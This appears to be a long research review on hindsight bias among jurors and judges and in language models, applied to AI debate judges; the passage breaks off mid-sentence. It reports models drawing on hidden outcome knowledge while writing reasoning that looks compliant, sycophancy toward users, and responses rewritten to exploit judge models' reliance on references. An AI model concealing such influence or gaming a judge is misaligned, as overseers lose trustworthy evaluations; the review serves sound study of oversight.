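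Conklin thinks his warning worked because people read it before the case, while earlier researchers gave theirs afterwards. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fischhoff's participants also read their warning before they saw the questions and answers. In the Duluth experiment, the judge gave the first part of the warning before the testimony, although jurors had already heard about the flood. Conklin's cases were also only a paragraph or two long, so the warning was still fresh when people gave their estimates. A juror in a real trial might have to remember it for weeks.

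### Professional court judges

Court judges have more practice than jurors at disregarding information, but they still show hindsight bias. In 1931 a New Jersey court penalised the executors of an estate for not selling its shares before the crash of 1929. The court wrote that it was common knowledge that a crash "was almost sure to occur".

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested American court judges in a 2001 study. They described a lawsuit, told the judges how an appeals court had ruled on it, and asked which ruling had been most likely. The judges tended to choose the ruling they had been told about. Conklin quotes the researchers' conclusion that the judges showed the bias "to the same extent as mock jurors and other laypersons". In a 1993 study by Anderson and colleagues, judges also showed the bias when they evaluated auditors. Anderson and colleagues later had state judges consider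 other possible outcomes, as Lowe and Reckers had done with jurors, but this made no difference to the judges' bias.

However, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich found little bias when they later asked judges about *probable cause*, the legal standard for whether the police have good enough reason to carry out a search. Judges apply it before a search, when the police ask for a warrant, and afterwards, when a defendant asks the court to exclude evidence from an unauthorised search. The judges they asked ruled much the same way whether or not they knew that the police had found something.

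The outcome of a search does influence people without legal training. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 study by Casper and colleagues in which students and people called for jury duty considered a man's lawsuit against the police for an illegal search. They were more sympathetic to him if the police had found nothing than if they had found damning evidence. But they were judging a lawsuit between the police and a man who might be a criminal, so the evidence may have reduced their sympathy for him without making them think the search was better justified.

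Legal rules probably explain part of the judges' success. Courts have written at length about what gives the police probable cause, including when an informant's tip is good enough. A judge can compare the facts known to the police with those earlier decisions, and the result of the search is irrelevant to that comparison. Judges have no such rules for guessing what an appeals court did, so they have to rely on what seems likely, which hindsight distorts.

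Practice may also help judges. When defendants ask a court to exclude evidence from a search, the search has nearly always found something. Judges presumably see many of these successful searches that were poorly justified, which should teach them that success is only weak evidence that a search was justified. Jurors usually decide only one case, so they don't get this experience.

Patent law provides a rough test of how much rules matter outside the laboratory. To guard against hindsight, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, used to require a specific reason for combining earlier inventions before a court could call the combination obvious. In 2007 the Supreme Court relaxed this requirement in *KSR v. Teleflex* but reminded courts to beware of the bias, as the legal blog post *Hindsight Bias – In Science & in the Law* mentions.

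Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, found that courts ruled inventions obvious substantially more often after the decision. By Lunney and Johnson's count, obviousness accounted for less than 5% of patent holders' defeats in 2005 and nearly 20% afterward. The rule clearly affected the results, but this doesn't show that hindsight bias caused the increase, because the Supreme Court meant to make obviousness easier to prove, and Lunney and Johnson believe that courts had been too reluctant to find it.

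Rules also seem to help only people who know how to use them. Mandel's participants were biased even when he gave them the Federal Circuit's requirement. In Swedish courts, lay judges without legal training sit alongside professionals. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) asked 239 professional and 372 lay judges there how far a witness's criminal record affected his credibility. Giving reasons for and against reduced bias slightly among the professionals but not among the lay judges. This suggests that a method can work for experts and fail for jurors, although the study did not test hindsight bias and both groups showed little bias to begin with.

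### Hiding the outcome

The surest remedy would be to keep the outcome from jurors until they have decided what was foreseeable. Mandel proposed this for patent trials. The jury would first hear about the problem and the earlier technology, without seeing the invention, and decide whether any solution was obvious. If it decided that none was, the inventor would win on this point. Otherwise the jury would see the invention and write down reasons it might not have been obvious. A court judge who decides a case alone can't use this method, because the judge has to know the invention to run the trial.

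The outcome is harder to hide in a negligence case. Jurors can guess from the fact of a trial that somebody suffered harm, and the plaintiff may come to court in a wheelchair. In 1990 Horowitz and Bordens found that defendants do better when a court splits the trial into parts, but Conklin reports mixed evidence on whether splitting it reduces hindsight bias.

### Instructions and opposing arguments

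A neutral judge can warn jurors about hindsight and ask them to imagine other outcomes, but can't argue that a particular one was likely. A defence lawyer can give the same warning, then describe another outcome in detail and explain which facts made it likely. The lawyer can also repeat the warning whenever a witness mentions something that nobody knew at the time.

A lawyer can also present hindsight as the other side's trick. Jurors who don't notice their own bias may ignore a general remark about how people think, but they may be more careful if they think someone is trying to manipulate them. This might explain why Stallard and Worthington's "Monday morning quarterbacks" argument worked, while Kamin and Rachlinski's lawyer, who mainly talked about wasted money, failed. No experiment seems to have tested this directly, and the Duluth groups were too small for the contrast to prove much.

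The plaintiff's lawyer can do all this too, and can also point to the outcome. Conklin mentions a 2006 study in which a computer animation of an accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text with a diagram. Jurors may also reject the defence's warning altogether. JD Supra's *Don't Just Warn About Hindsight* describes two mock trials in which defence lawyers asked jurors to consider only what people had known at the time. While deliberating, the jurors kept citing the outcome as proof that the problem had been obvious, and they said afterwards that this didn't trouble them.

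These jurors apparently thought that the outcome was relevant, and people find relevant information hard to ignore. Engel, Golder and Rahal tested 1,432 Americans with evidence that courts don't allow. Learning about a defendant's earlier convictions never made them significantly more likely to find him guilty, but evidence from an illegal wiretap had a strong effect. Attempts to counter the bias reduced it but didn't remove it. An argument explaining why the outcome is weak evidence about the earlier decision may therefore work better than an order to ignore the outcome.

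The main weakness of an opponent's argument is that the opponent wants to win. A defence lawyer will warn jurors about hindsight bias whether or not the defendant was careless, just as the opponent in an AI debate may attack an answer whether or not it is wrong. If the warning makes jurors more lenient in every case, it will prevent some unfair verdicts but also let some careless defendants escape liability.

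To tell whether a lawyer's argument against hindsight makes jurors more accurate or only more lenient, researchers would need to test it on two kinds of case. In the first, people who don't know the outcome should think the precaution unnecessary, as most did in Duluth. In the second, they should think it clearly necessary. An argument that made jurors more accurate would reduce findings of negligence in the first kind of case but not in the second. If it reduced them equally in both, it would only have made jurors more reluctant to blame anyone.

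## Language models told to ignore what they know

The judge in an AI debate is often a language model, so it matters whether a model can ignore an answer it knows when a prompt tells it to. The model may have learned the answer in training or read it in the prompt. Researchers have tested both cases, with different results.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Developers want to measure models' forecasting ability without waiting years for the outcomes. One shortcut is to ask about past events and tell the model to use only knowledge from before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this.

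The study tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs, the dates when their training data end, so every model had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 were meant to have outcomes no model could know. The models were told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had resolved. If this instruction worked, they should do about equally well on both sets.

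Li and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The models averaged about 0.24 on questions whose answers they couldn't know, hardly better than always saying 50%. On questions whose answers they could know, they averaged about 0.11 without the instruction. The instruction made these scores worse, as it should, but it closed only 48% of the gap, leaving about 0.07 points. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contain so much about elections and wars.

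Asking the models to reason in writing before they answered did not close the gap, although with the instruction in place, more than 98% of the written reasoning contained no open reference to later events. Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by January 2024 a 4% chance, it cited only how rare such ceasefires are. A sensible forecaster in 2022 could have written the same, so the reasoning behind a single forecast may not show whether the outcome influenced it.

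The three models with special training in reasoning had larger gaps than the other six (0.097 against 0.067 when all nine reasoned in writing). Li and colleagues think this training rewards models both for reasoning that looks obedient and for correct answers, so models learn to justify an answer they already have. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the reasoning models may instead have remembered more outcomes.

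The later questions may simply have been harder. A model that obeyed the instruction perfectly would have to forecast about two years or more ahead for them, but at most about 15 months ahead for the earlier ones. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 and 0.243 in the first two weeks of each question. But they could read the latest news, so their scores don't fully rule out a difference in difficulty for the models.

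A better test compares two models on the same questions. Events from the last quarter of 2024 fell before the reported cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on questions about these events and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it was not a better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff, which question difficulty can't easily explain.

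The division between known and unknown questions seems to have been imperfect. One question classed as unknowable was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. They did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have known this, since its reported cutoff was that same month. Mistakes like this would make the gap look smaller than it is, so they don't weaken the conclusion.

The result resembles hindsight bias in people, which warnings have also mostly failed to reduce, but the causes may differ. People who learn an outcome usually had some earlier view of the subject, which they then fail to recall or rebuild, whereas a model that learned the outcome in training may never have had an earlier view of that question. No one can ask the same model what it would have forecast without that part of its training, so Li and colleagues had to infer the leak from accuracy.

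### Recall triggered by a date

A date is sometimes enough to make a model draw on what it knows about later events. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly snapshots of US economic data and asked for hypotheses about where the market was heading. Some prompts included the date, and others had every clue to it removed. Jia measured how much more often the models predicted falls in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, than in 36 calm ones.

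Adding the date significantly widened this difference in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure it. Model size didn't explain the pattern. Newer training methods could, or just more recent training data, but Jia could not separate the two.

Jia also shifted the dates on real data by five and a half years. The models' pessimism tended to change with the false date, by about 50 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5, so the models were not relying on the figures alone. However, some of what a model associates with a date is legitimate to use, because people in September 2008 also knew there was a crisis.

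In finance, researchers often test models on old news and treat the results as forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to check for leaks. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is the total probability of the two definite answers:

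recall = *P*(up) + *P*(down)

In July 2020, for example, Kodak's shares rose by roughly 318% within a single day after the company announced a government loan. Given only the company's name and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Average recall fell almost to zero for dates after the model's cutoff in December 2023.

Gao and colleagues then had the model predict share prices from headlines. Its predictions were more informative where recall was high. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between prediction and return by about 32%. In a similar test on companies' capital spending, the link strengthened by about 12%. Heavily reported events may be both easier to remember and easier to predict, which would also explain the pattern. Gao and colleagues point out that the pattern disappeared after the cutoff, but this is weak evidence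 against that explanation, because recall was then too low to vary much.

Removing names and dates takes away the cue for recall but leaves the knowledge in the model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which neither removing these details nor instructing the model to respect historical boundaries prevented recall.

### An outcome shown in the prompt

A debate judge reads the proposed answer in its prompt, whether or not its training covered the question, so researchers can run the same model with and without the answer. The run without it gives them the foresight judgment that Li and colleagues lacked.

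Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested language models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, Jhang told them that one outcome had happened and asked what they would have predicted. In some prompts, Jhang also told them to set the outcome aside and judge from the situation alone. Jhang asked for either a single estimate or five weighted ones, to see whether considering several numbers would reduce bias.

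The table gives the average change from the foresight estimate in percentage points. A positive figure means hindsight bias.

| Model | No instruction, one estimate | Instruction, one estimate | Instruction, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | +46.0 | −2.3 | −2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.8 | −3.2 | −1.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −3.1 | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +9.0 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
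| gpt-oss-120b | +49.6 | 0.0 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +46.4 | −7.8 | −2.0 |

With the instruction and one estimate, no model showed hindsight bias on average, and most overcorrected slightly, which is much better than people usually do. The increases of almost 50 points without the instruction are too large to be ordinary hindsight bias. Those models may have thought they were being asked what had happened, so the instruction may have worked mainly by clarifying the question, as it may have for the students in Konstanz.

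Asking for five estimates did not reliably reduce the bias. It brought both versions of Gemini closer to zero, but it introduced a bias of about 6 points in gpt-oss-120b. The test provides little evidence about considering the opposite, because that method requires people to come up with reasons for another outcome, and these models only had to give more numbers.

An average bias near zero can also come from large errors that cancel out. If a model is 20 points too high on one question and 20 points too low on the next, its average bias is zero.

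### Hiding the information from the model

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured such errors case by case. They wrote 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth, blinded version that mentioned neither. GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B answered every version.

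For each answer, Christian and Mazor took the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no" and compared it with the same model's value for the blinded version. A difference of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7. The table gives the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
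| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave without information about race and gender. The instruction closest to a hypothetical design, which asked what the model would have decided without knowing, moved them furthest. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, so a model can look fairer overall while its answers in individual cases get worse. Some of the added distance may come from the wording of the instructions, which often made "yes" more likely in general, rather than from a failure to ignore race and gender.

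Christian and Mazor then let the models consult a fresh copy of themselves that saw only the redacted scenario. When given the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than they had with no instruction, and no race or gender still had a significant advantage. But when the models could choose whether to consult the copy, they rarely did. Even when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted it only 24% of the time and Qwen 30%.

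The method worked less well against sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. In 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up, both models favored whichever side the prompt called the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to favor the user made it significantly biased against the user. Letting each model consult a copy of itself that hadn't been told which side was the user's greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't.

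These are older models, and Jhang's results suggest that newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the tasks and measures also differed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the models.

Hiding information from a model works only when that information is in the prompt. A fresh copy of the model has had the same training, so it would still contain the same information about the elections. A debate judge also has to see the answer it is ruling on. But a copy could answer the question before anyone proposes an answer, and the judge would then have a record of an independent view. Written records of this kind seem to reduce hindsight bias in people.

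### Judges given a reference answer

Developers often have a model grade answers against a reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 judge models would follow the reference when it contradicted what they knew. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told the judges to grade only by the reference. Half of the answers matched the wrong reference, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would be right 50% of the time.

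When the wrong references came at random from other questions, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. The problem disappeared when the replacement reference agreed with what the judge already believed, so the judges understood the task, but their own knowledge overrode the instruction. A stronger instruction reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

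Some of these references were absurd, so a judge could reasonably suspect an error in the answer key. Newer models also did much better. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same questions. One Qwen model lost 49.3 points, but the version that reasons before answering lost 13.8.

This seems to conflict with the forecasting experiment, in which the reasoning models had the larger gaps, but the two tasks make different demands. To follow an answer key, a model only has to compare two texts, which it can do correctly even if it believes the key is wrong. To forecast as if it didn't know the outcome, it has to work out what it would otherwise have thought, which people with hindsight bias also find hard.

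A judge in a debate has to decide whether an answer is right, so it should rely on its own knowledge where that is sound. But it may give too much weight to the answer in front of it. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this with good reference answers. Seeing a reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at choosing the better of two ordinary responses by 4.7 points, but lowered it by 1.7 points when another model had rewritten the worse response to exploit the reference. On harder tasks, more than 45% of attempts to exploit a judge's reliance on the reference solution succeeded against QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The judges favored responses that resembled the reference even when the approach didn't suit the problem.

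## Whether seeing an AI's proposed answer inflates its apparent support

A judge in an AI debate usually reads the proposed answer before weighing the evidence for it. If this affects the judge as hindsight affects other people, the answer will look better supported than it is. The argument has three premises:

1. Knowing an answer makes the evidence for it seem stronger.
2. A proposed answer affects a judge as a known answer would.
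3. The stronger-looking evidence changes the judge's verdict.

Most experiments on hindsight bias test only the first premise, because their participants learned the answer as a fact.

### Using the same clue twice

Knowing an answer almost certainly changes how people read the evidence for it. Hedden denies only that this is a mistake, arguing that the truth is a clue to what the evidence supported all along.

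An AI's answer can be a clue of the same kind. If a reliable system concludes that a contract is void, a judge who found the documents ambiguous has some reason to think that they favor that conclusion. But the judge mustn't use this clue twice. Suppose there are two possible answers, which the judge thinks equally likely at first, and the AI is right 75% of the time. The AI's choice then makes its answer three times as likely as the other (0.75/0.25). If the documents independently favor the answer by a factor of *L*, the final odds are:

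odds = 3 × *L*

Here *L* has to measure how strong the documents would look to somebody who hadn't seen the AI's answer. If they are evenly balanced, *L* is 1 and the answer should get a probability of 75%. A judge who has seen the answer might feel that the documents favor it by two to one. That gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, although the only thing in the answer's favor is still that the AI chose it. Hedden's argument may justify the judge's new opinion of the documents, but it doesn't justify counting that opinion as support independent of the AI's word. If the AI relied on the same documents, its answer and the documents aren't independent evidence, so multiplying overstates the answer's support even when *L* is judged without seeing the answer.

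### Known answers and proposed answers

The main objection to the argument is that people in hindsight experiments believe the answer, while a judge knows a proposed answer may be wrong. Belief seems to matter a great deal. Fischhoff's false endings shifted the estimates of students who believed them, but the bias broke down when Hasher and colleagues discredited the answer.

Just seeing the answer isn't enough to cause hindsight bias either. In *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021) had 292 people estimate the populations of countries. People who saw the true figures showed hindsight bias, but people who saw the same numbers and believed they were film budgets did not.

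A judge's position lies between these cases, because the AI's answer is clearly relevant but neither established nor discredited. Slovic and Fischhoff compared people who knew a study's result with people who only supposed it, and their findings suggest that supposing something has a weaker effect than believing it.

Seeing a proposed answer can still have an effect, though. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility, such as a future event, was true after being asked to explain or imagine it. Koehler argued that people do these tasks by temporarily assuming the hypothesis is true and checking how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they see the problem in the hypothesis's terms, interpret the evidence to suit it and look for information that bears on it. They give other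 possibilities less attention, so they become more confident in the hypothesis.

Hirt and Markman go further and write that merely naming a future event for people to think about makes it seem more likely to them. According to later work by Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently found that giving people an explanation for something increases their confidence in it.

Checking a proposed answer is much like the task Koehler describes. The judge supposes the answer is right and sees whether the evidence fits, often with the AI's explanation at hand. This supports a weaker version of the second premise, that a proposed answer raises a judge's confidence somewhat, but less than a known answer would.

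### When the verdict changes

Hindsight bias normally affects people who already know the outcome. The mock jurors in the Duluth experiment may have overestimated how foreseeable the flood was, but they knew it had happened. A judge in an AI debate doesn't know the right answer, so evidence that looks stronger than it is may lead the judge to the wrong one.

Inflated support leads the judge to a wrong verdict only in some cases. If an AI is right 75% of the time and the documents favor the other answer by four to one, the odds that the AI's answer is right are 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, and the judge should reject it. If seeing the answer makes the documents look only two to one against it, the odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 60%, and the judge accepts it. The same mistake does no harm to the verdict when the AI's answer is right, and may even correct it.

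A judge with no useful evidence would accept the answer either way, since 75% is already more than half. Such a judge would reasonably accept every answer the AI gave, including the wrong ones, so false endorsements don't by themselves reveal a bias. This also makes it hard to interpret Elasky and colleagues' finding that a one-sided defence makes AI judges agree more with the proposer, whether the proposer is right or wrong.

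### Recchia and colleagues' first study

The most detailed evidence on human judges comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*. They ran two studies with 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability without help, and only 55% of these initial judgments were correct. They then questioned the AI freely and gave a new probability. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. The researchers had asked the AI the questions beforehand, and they gave each person three it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly.

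Half the participants also read two arguments before the conversation, one for each possible answer, both written by the AI.

The probability people assigned to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81% on average. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when the answer was right. Recchia and colleagues measured the changes in log-odds. The table also shows them as the factor by which the odds of the AI's answer grew.

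| | Change in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer right | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| AI's answer wrong | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| No arguments shown beforehand | 1.60 | 5.0 |
| Arguments for both answers shown | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Change that a source right 75% of the time warrants | 1.10 | 3.0 |

The last row is a benchmark. If the odds start even, a source that is right 75% of the time justifies a probability of 75%. Participants started slightly above even, at 53%, so the same source justified a rise to 77%, but they went 4 points further.

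This small excess does not prove that they were biased. Nobody had told them the 75% figure, and their average change would be correct for a source that is right 79% of the time, which is a fair reading of "most of the time". When people don't know how reliable a source is, Bayes's rule gives no unique right answer without further assumptions, as Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) point out in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP means "data-generating process", here the way a source produces its advice).

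The conversation may also have taught people something. Suppose it gave each person a separate clue that pointed to the right answer three times out of four. A perfect judge who combined this clue with the AI's reliability would have average log-odds equivalent to about 82% for the AI's answer. This is above 77% because the AI is usually right, so a good clue usually supports its answer.

Finally, the 81% comes from averaging log-odds, which gives extreme answers a lot of weight. If half of a group says 50% and the other half says 99%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but averaging the log-odds gives 91%.

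Moving towards wrong answers doesn't prove bias either. A judge who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones should triple the odds of any answer it proposes. Participants raised the odds by less than that for wrong answers and by more for right ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent.

After talking to the AI, participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting its answer. They found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI had been wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers. Their problem was choosing which answers to reject, rather than accepting too many overall. Inflated support could explain only the wrong answers they accepted.

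The 72 successes came partly because the models were weak. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. A more consistent model would give a judge fewer such chances to find the right answer.

### Arguments for both answers

If attention to one answer inflates its apparent support, an argument for the other answer should reduce that inflation. People who read arguments for both answers moved less towards the AI's answer, and their average change was almost exactly what the benchmark warrants. People who did not read both moved as if the AI were right 83% of the time. The group that read both arguments was also more accurate when the AI was wrong.

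This fits Koehler's account, but a simpler explanation is that people who have just watched an AI argue for two opposite answers may trust it less, however they read the evidence. Lower trust alone would make them better at rejecting wrong answers and worse at accepting right ones. Recchia and colleagues did not find that people got worse at accepting right answers, but they also found no sign that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The better accuracy on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis of one question per person.

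Reading both arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall (73% against 69%), and it made people's probability estimates worse. Those who read the arguments had an average Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for those who didn't (lower is better). The researchers probably added up the errors on both answers, which doubles the usual score. On that scale, always giving the AI's answer a 75% probability would score 0.375. Recchia and colleagues explain that people who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the AI, which usually helped their scores because it was right on three questions out of four. With a less reliable AI, the same confidence would hurt their scores.

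The chance of a £6 bonus made no significant difference. Participants would get it only if an AI that imitated their questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, and none of the AIs did.

### Confidence after online research

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on much the same subjects, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and adjusted their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they might research to check its answer.

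Researching the AI's answers made people more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The same happened in a second wave of 39 people, who earned an extra $15 for each of up to 45 correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants expected the AI to be right and became more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. This resembles the process Koehler describes, in which people search for information while assuming the answer is true.

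However, some of the questions might mislead anyone who researches them. For example, a legal website that states a rule but leaves out the exception can mislead both GPT-4 and a freelancer. To find out whether seeing the AI's answer caused the false confidence, we would need to know how confident people become in the same wrong answers when they research the questions without the AI.

Ten people in the study worked without AI and were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who saw GPT-4's answers (74%, or 73% with the extra research questions). So seeing the answers didn't noticeably reduce accuracy, though ten people are too few to rule out a difference of several points. The scores of those who worked alone varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 for those who saw the answers. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main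 study, and two others scored lower than almost all 106. Anyone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%, so the narrow spread among those who saw the answers suggests that most of them stayed close to what GPT-4 proposed.

The three probabilities also allow a rough estimate of how far reading the answer moved people. Among people without the extra research questions, the log-odds of the *correct* answer rose by 1.17. About 0.77 of this came during the research, which leaves 0.40 for reading GPT-4's answer. Suppose people moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong. Three in four moves were then towards the correct answer and one in four was away from it, so the average gain was half the size of each move, and each move was about 0.8. That is less than the 1.10 that a source of this reliability warrants.

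So people probably didn't overreact when they first read the answer. If they moved further towards right answers than wrong ones, as they had by the end of the study, the average move was even smaller. If reading the answer did distort their judgment, it probably did so later, when they chose what to look up and how to interpret what they found. That would be a problem for protocols in which a judge reads an answer and then investigates it.

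The extra research questions didn't help. In the first wave, people who received them were slightly less accurate than those who didn't (72% versus 74%). Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Recchia and colleagues also warn of an *implicit consultancy effect*. Hiding the answer may not protect a judge who can guess it. For example, someone checking whether a capable model is telling the truth about its own goals already knows what it will claim, and may expect the claim to be right because the model usually is.

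### Judging before seeing the answer

If seeing a proposed answer distorts how a judge reads the evidence, judging the evidence before seeing the answer should help. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessments together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the assessments, and could then revise it.

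When the AI reported a finding, radiologists who saw its report from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had made their own judgment first. The system showed a red flag whenever its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could also compare findings just above and just below that threshold, where the X-ray evidence should be about equally strong. The flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by about 24 percentage points when they saw it from the start, and by 11 points when they had judged first.

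The radiologists who saw the AI's assessments immediately followed both good and bad advice. On findings where experts seldom disagree, they were slightly more accurate than the others when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists. For findings that needed urgent treatment, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with a flag.

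Judging first may have made the radiologists read the X-rays better, or it may only have made them unwilling to change an answer they had already entered. They revised only 70 of 10,560 assessments, including 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. A judge who writes down an opinion before seeing the AI's answer may be less swayed by that answer, but may also ignore good objections to the first opinion.

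A larger and newer experiment found no clear advantage for judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the analysis of a customised GPT-4 before or after making their own diagnoses. Doctors who saw it before scored 85%, and those who saw it after scored 82%. The difference was not significant, though those who saw it before did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The doctors who worked first had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis, while the AI alone scored 87%. An AI's influence tends to help people when the AI is better than they are, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the influence was excessive.

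Everett and colleagues showed that the order also matters for the AI. When GPT-4 received a doctor's answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with only 3% when it worked first. They report that GPT-4 was sometimes influenced by the doctor's answers even though they had told it to disregard them.

People who have judged first do sometimes change their minds a lot. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists gave a numerical estimate from tissue images, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one. The researchers measured the weight they gave to the AI:

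weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a pathologist says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, and people moved towards the AI whether this improved their estimate or made it worse. But averaging two estimates is sensible when both are about equally good, so a weight of 0.51 isn't necessarily a mistake. Adjusting a number is also easier than reversing a diagnosis, which may be why Fogliato's radiologists changed so little.

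Arguments can be more persuasive than a flag or a number. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, then discussed them with a GPT-4o consultant that argued for a randomly assigned side. In 140 sessions, the person was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Only 49.3% of these people were still right at the end. In 83 other sessions, the person was wrong at first and the consultant argued for the right answer, and 74.7% of these people switched to it. People were therefore more likely to change their minds when the consultant was right. But more people had started out right than wrong, so accuracy across both groups fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

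This partly supports the third premise, because an AI that defends an answer can change somebody's verdict even after they have committed to a different one. But it doesn't show that seeing the answer distorted how people read the evidence. The consultant also gave them arguments and cited sources, and a misleading argument can persuade an unbiased reader.

When an AI gives an answer without arguments, people often move towards it less than one might expect. Kovach and colleagues showed 377 Americans a series of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's answer, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. Over more than 60,000 pairs of estimates, they moved towards the AI's answer by only 7 percentage points on average. People who already put the chance above roughly 62% barely moved when the AI's answer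 was "over 21". A second opinion that agrees with one's own is usually a reason for more confidence, and these people should also have become more confident if the AI's answer had made the faces look older. Kovach and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of radiologists who seemed to give an AI's advice too little weight relative to their own views.

### Separating hindsight from anchoring and deference

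A judge who accepts more answers after seeing them could be doing one of three things:

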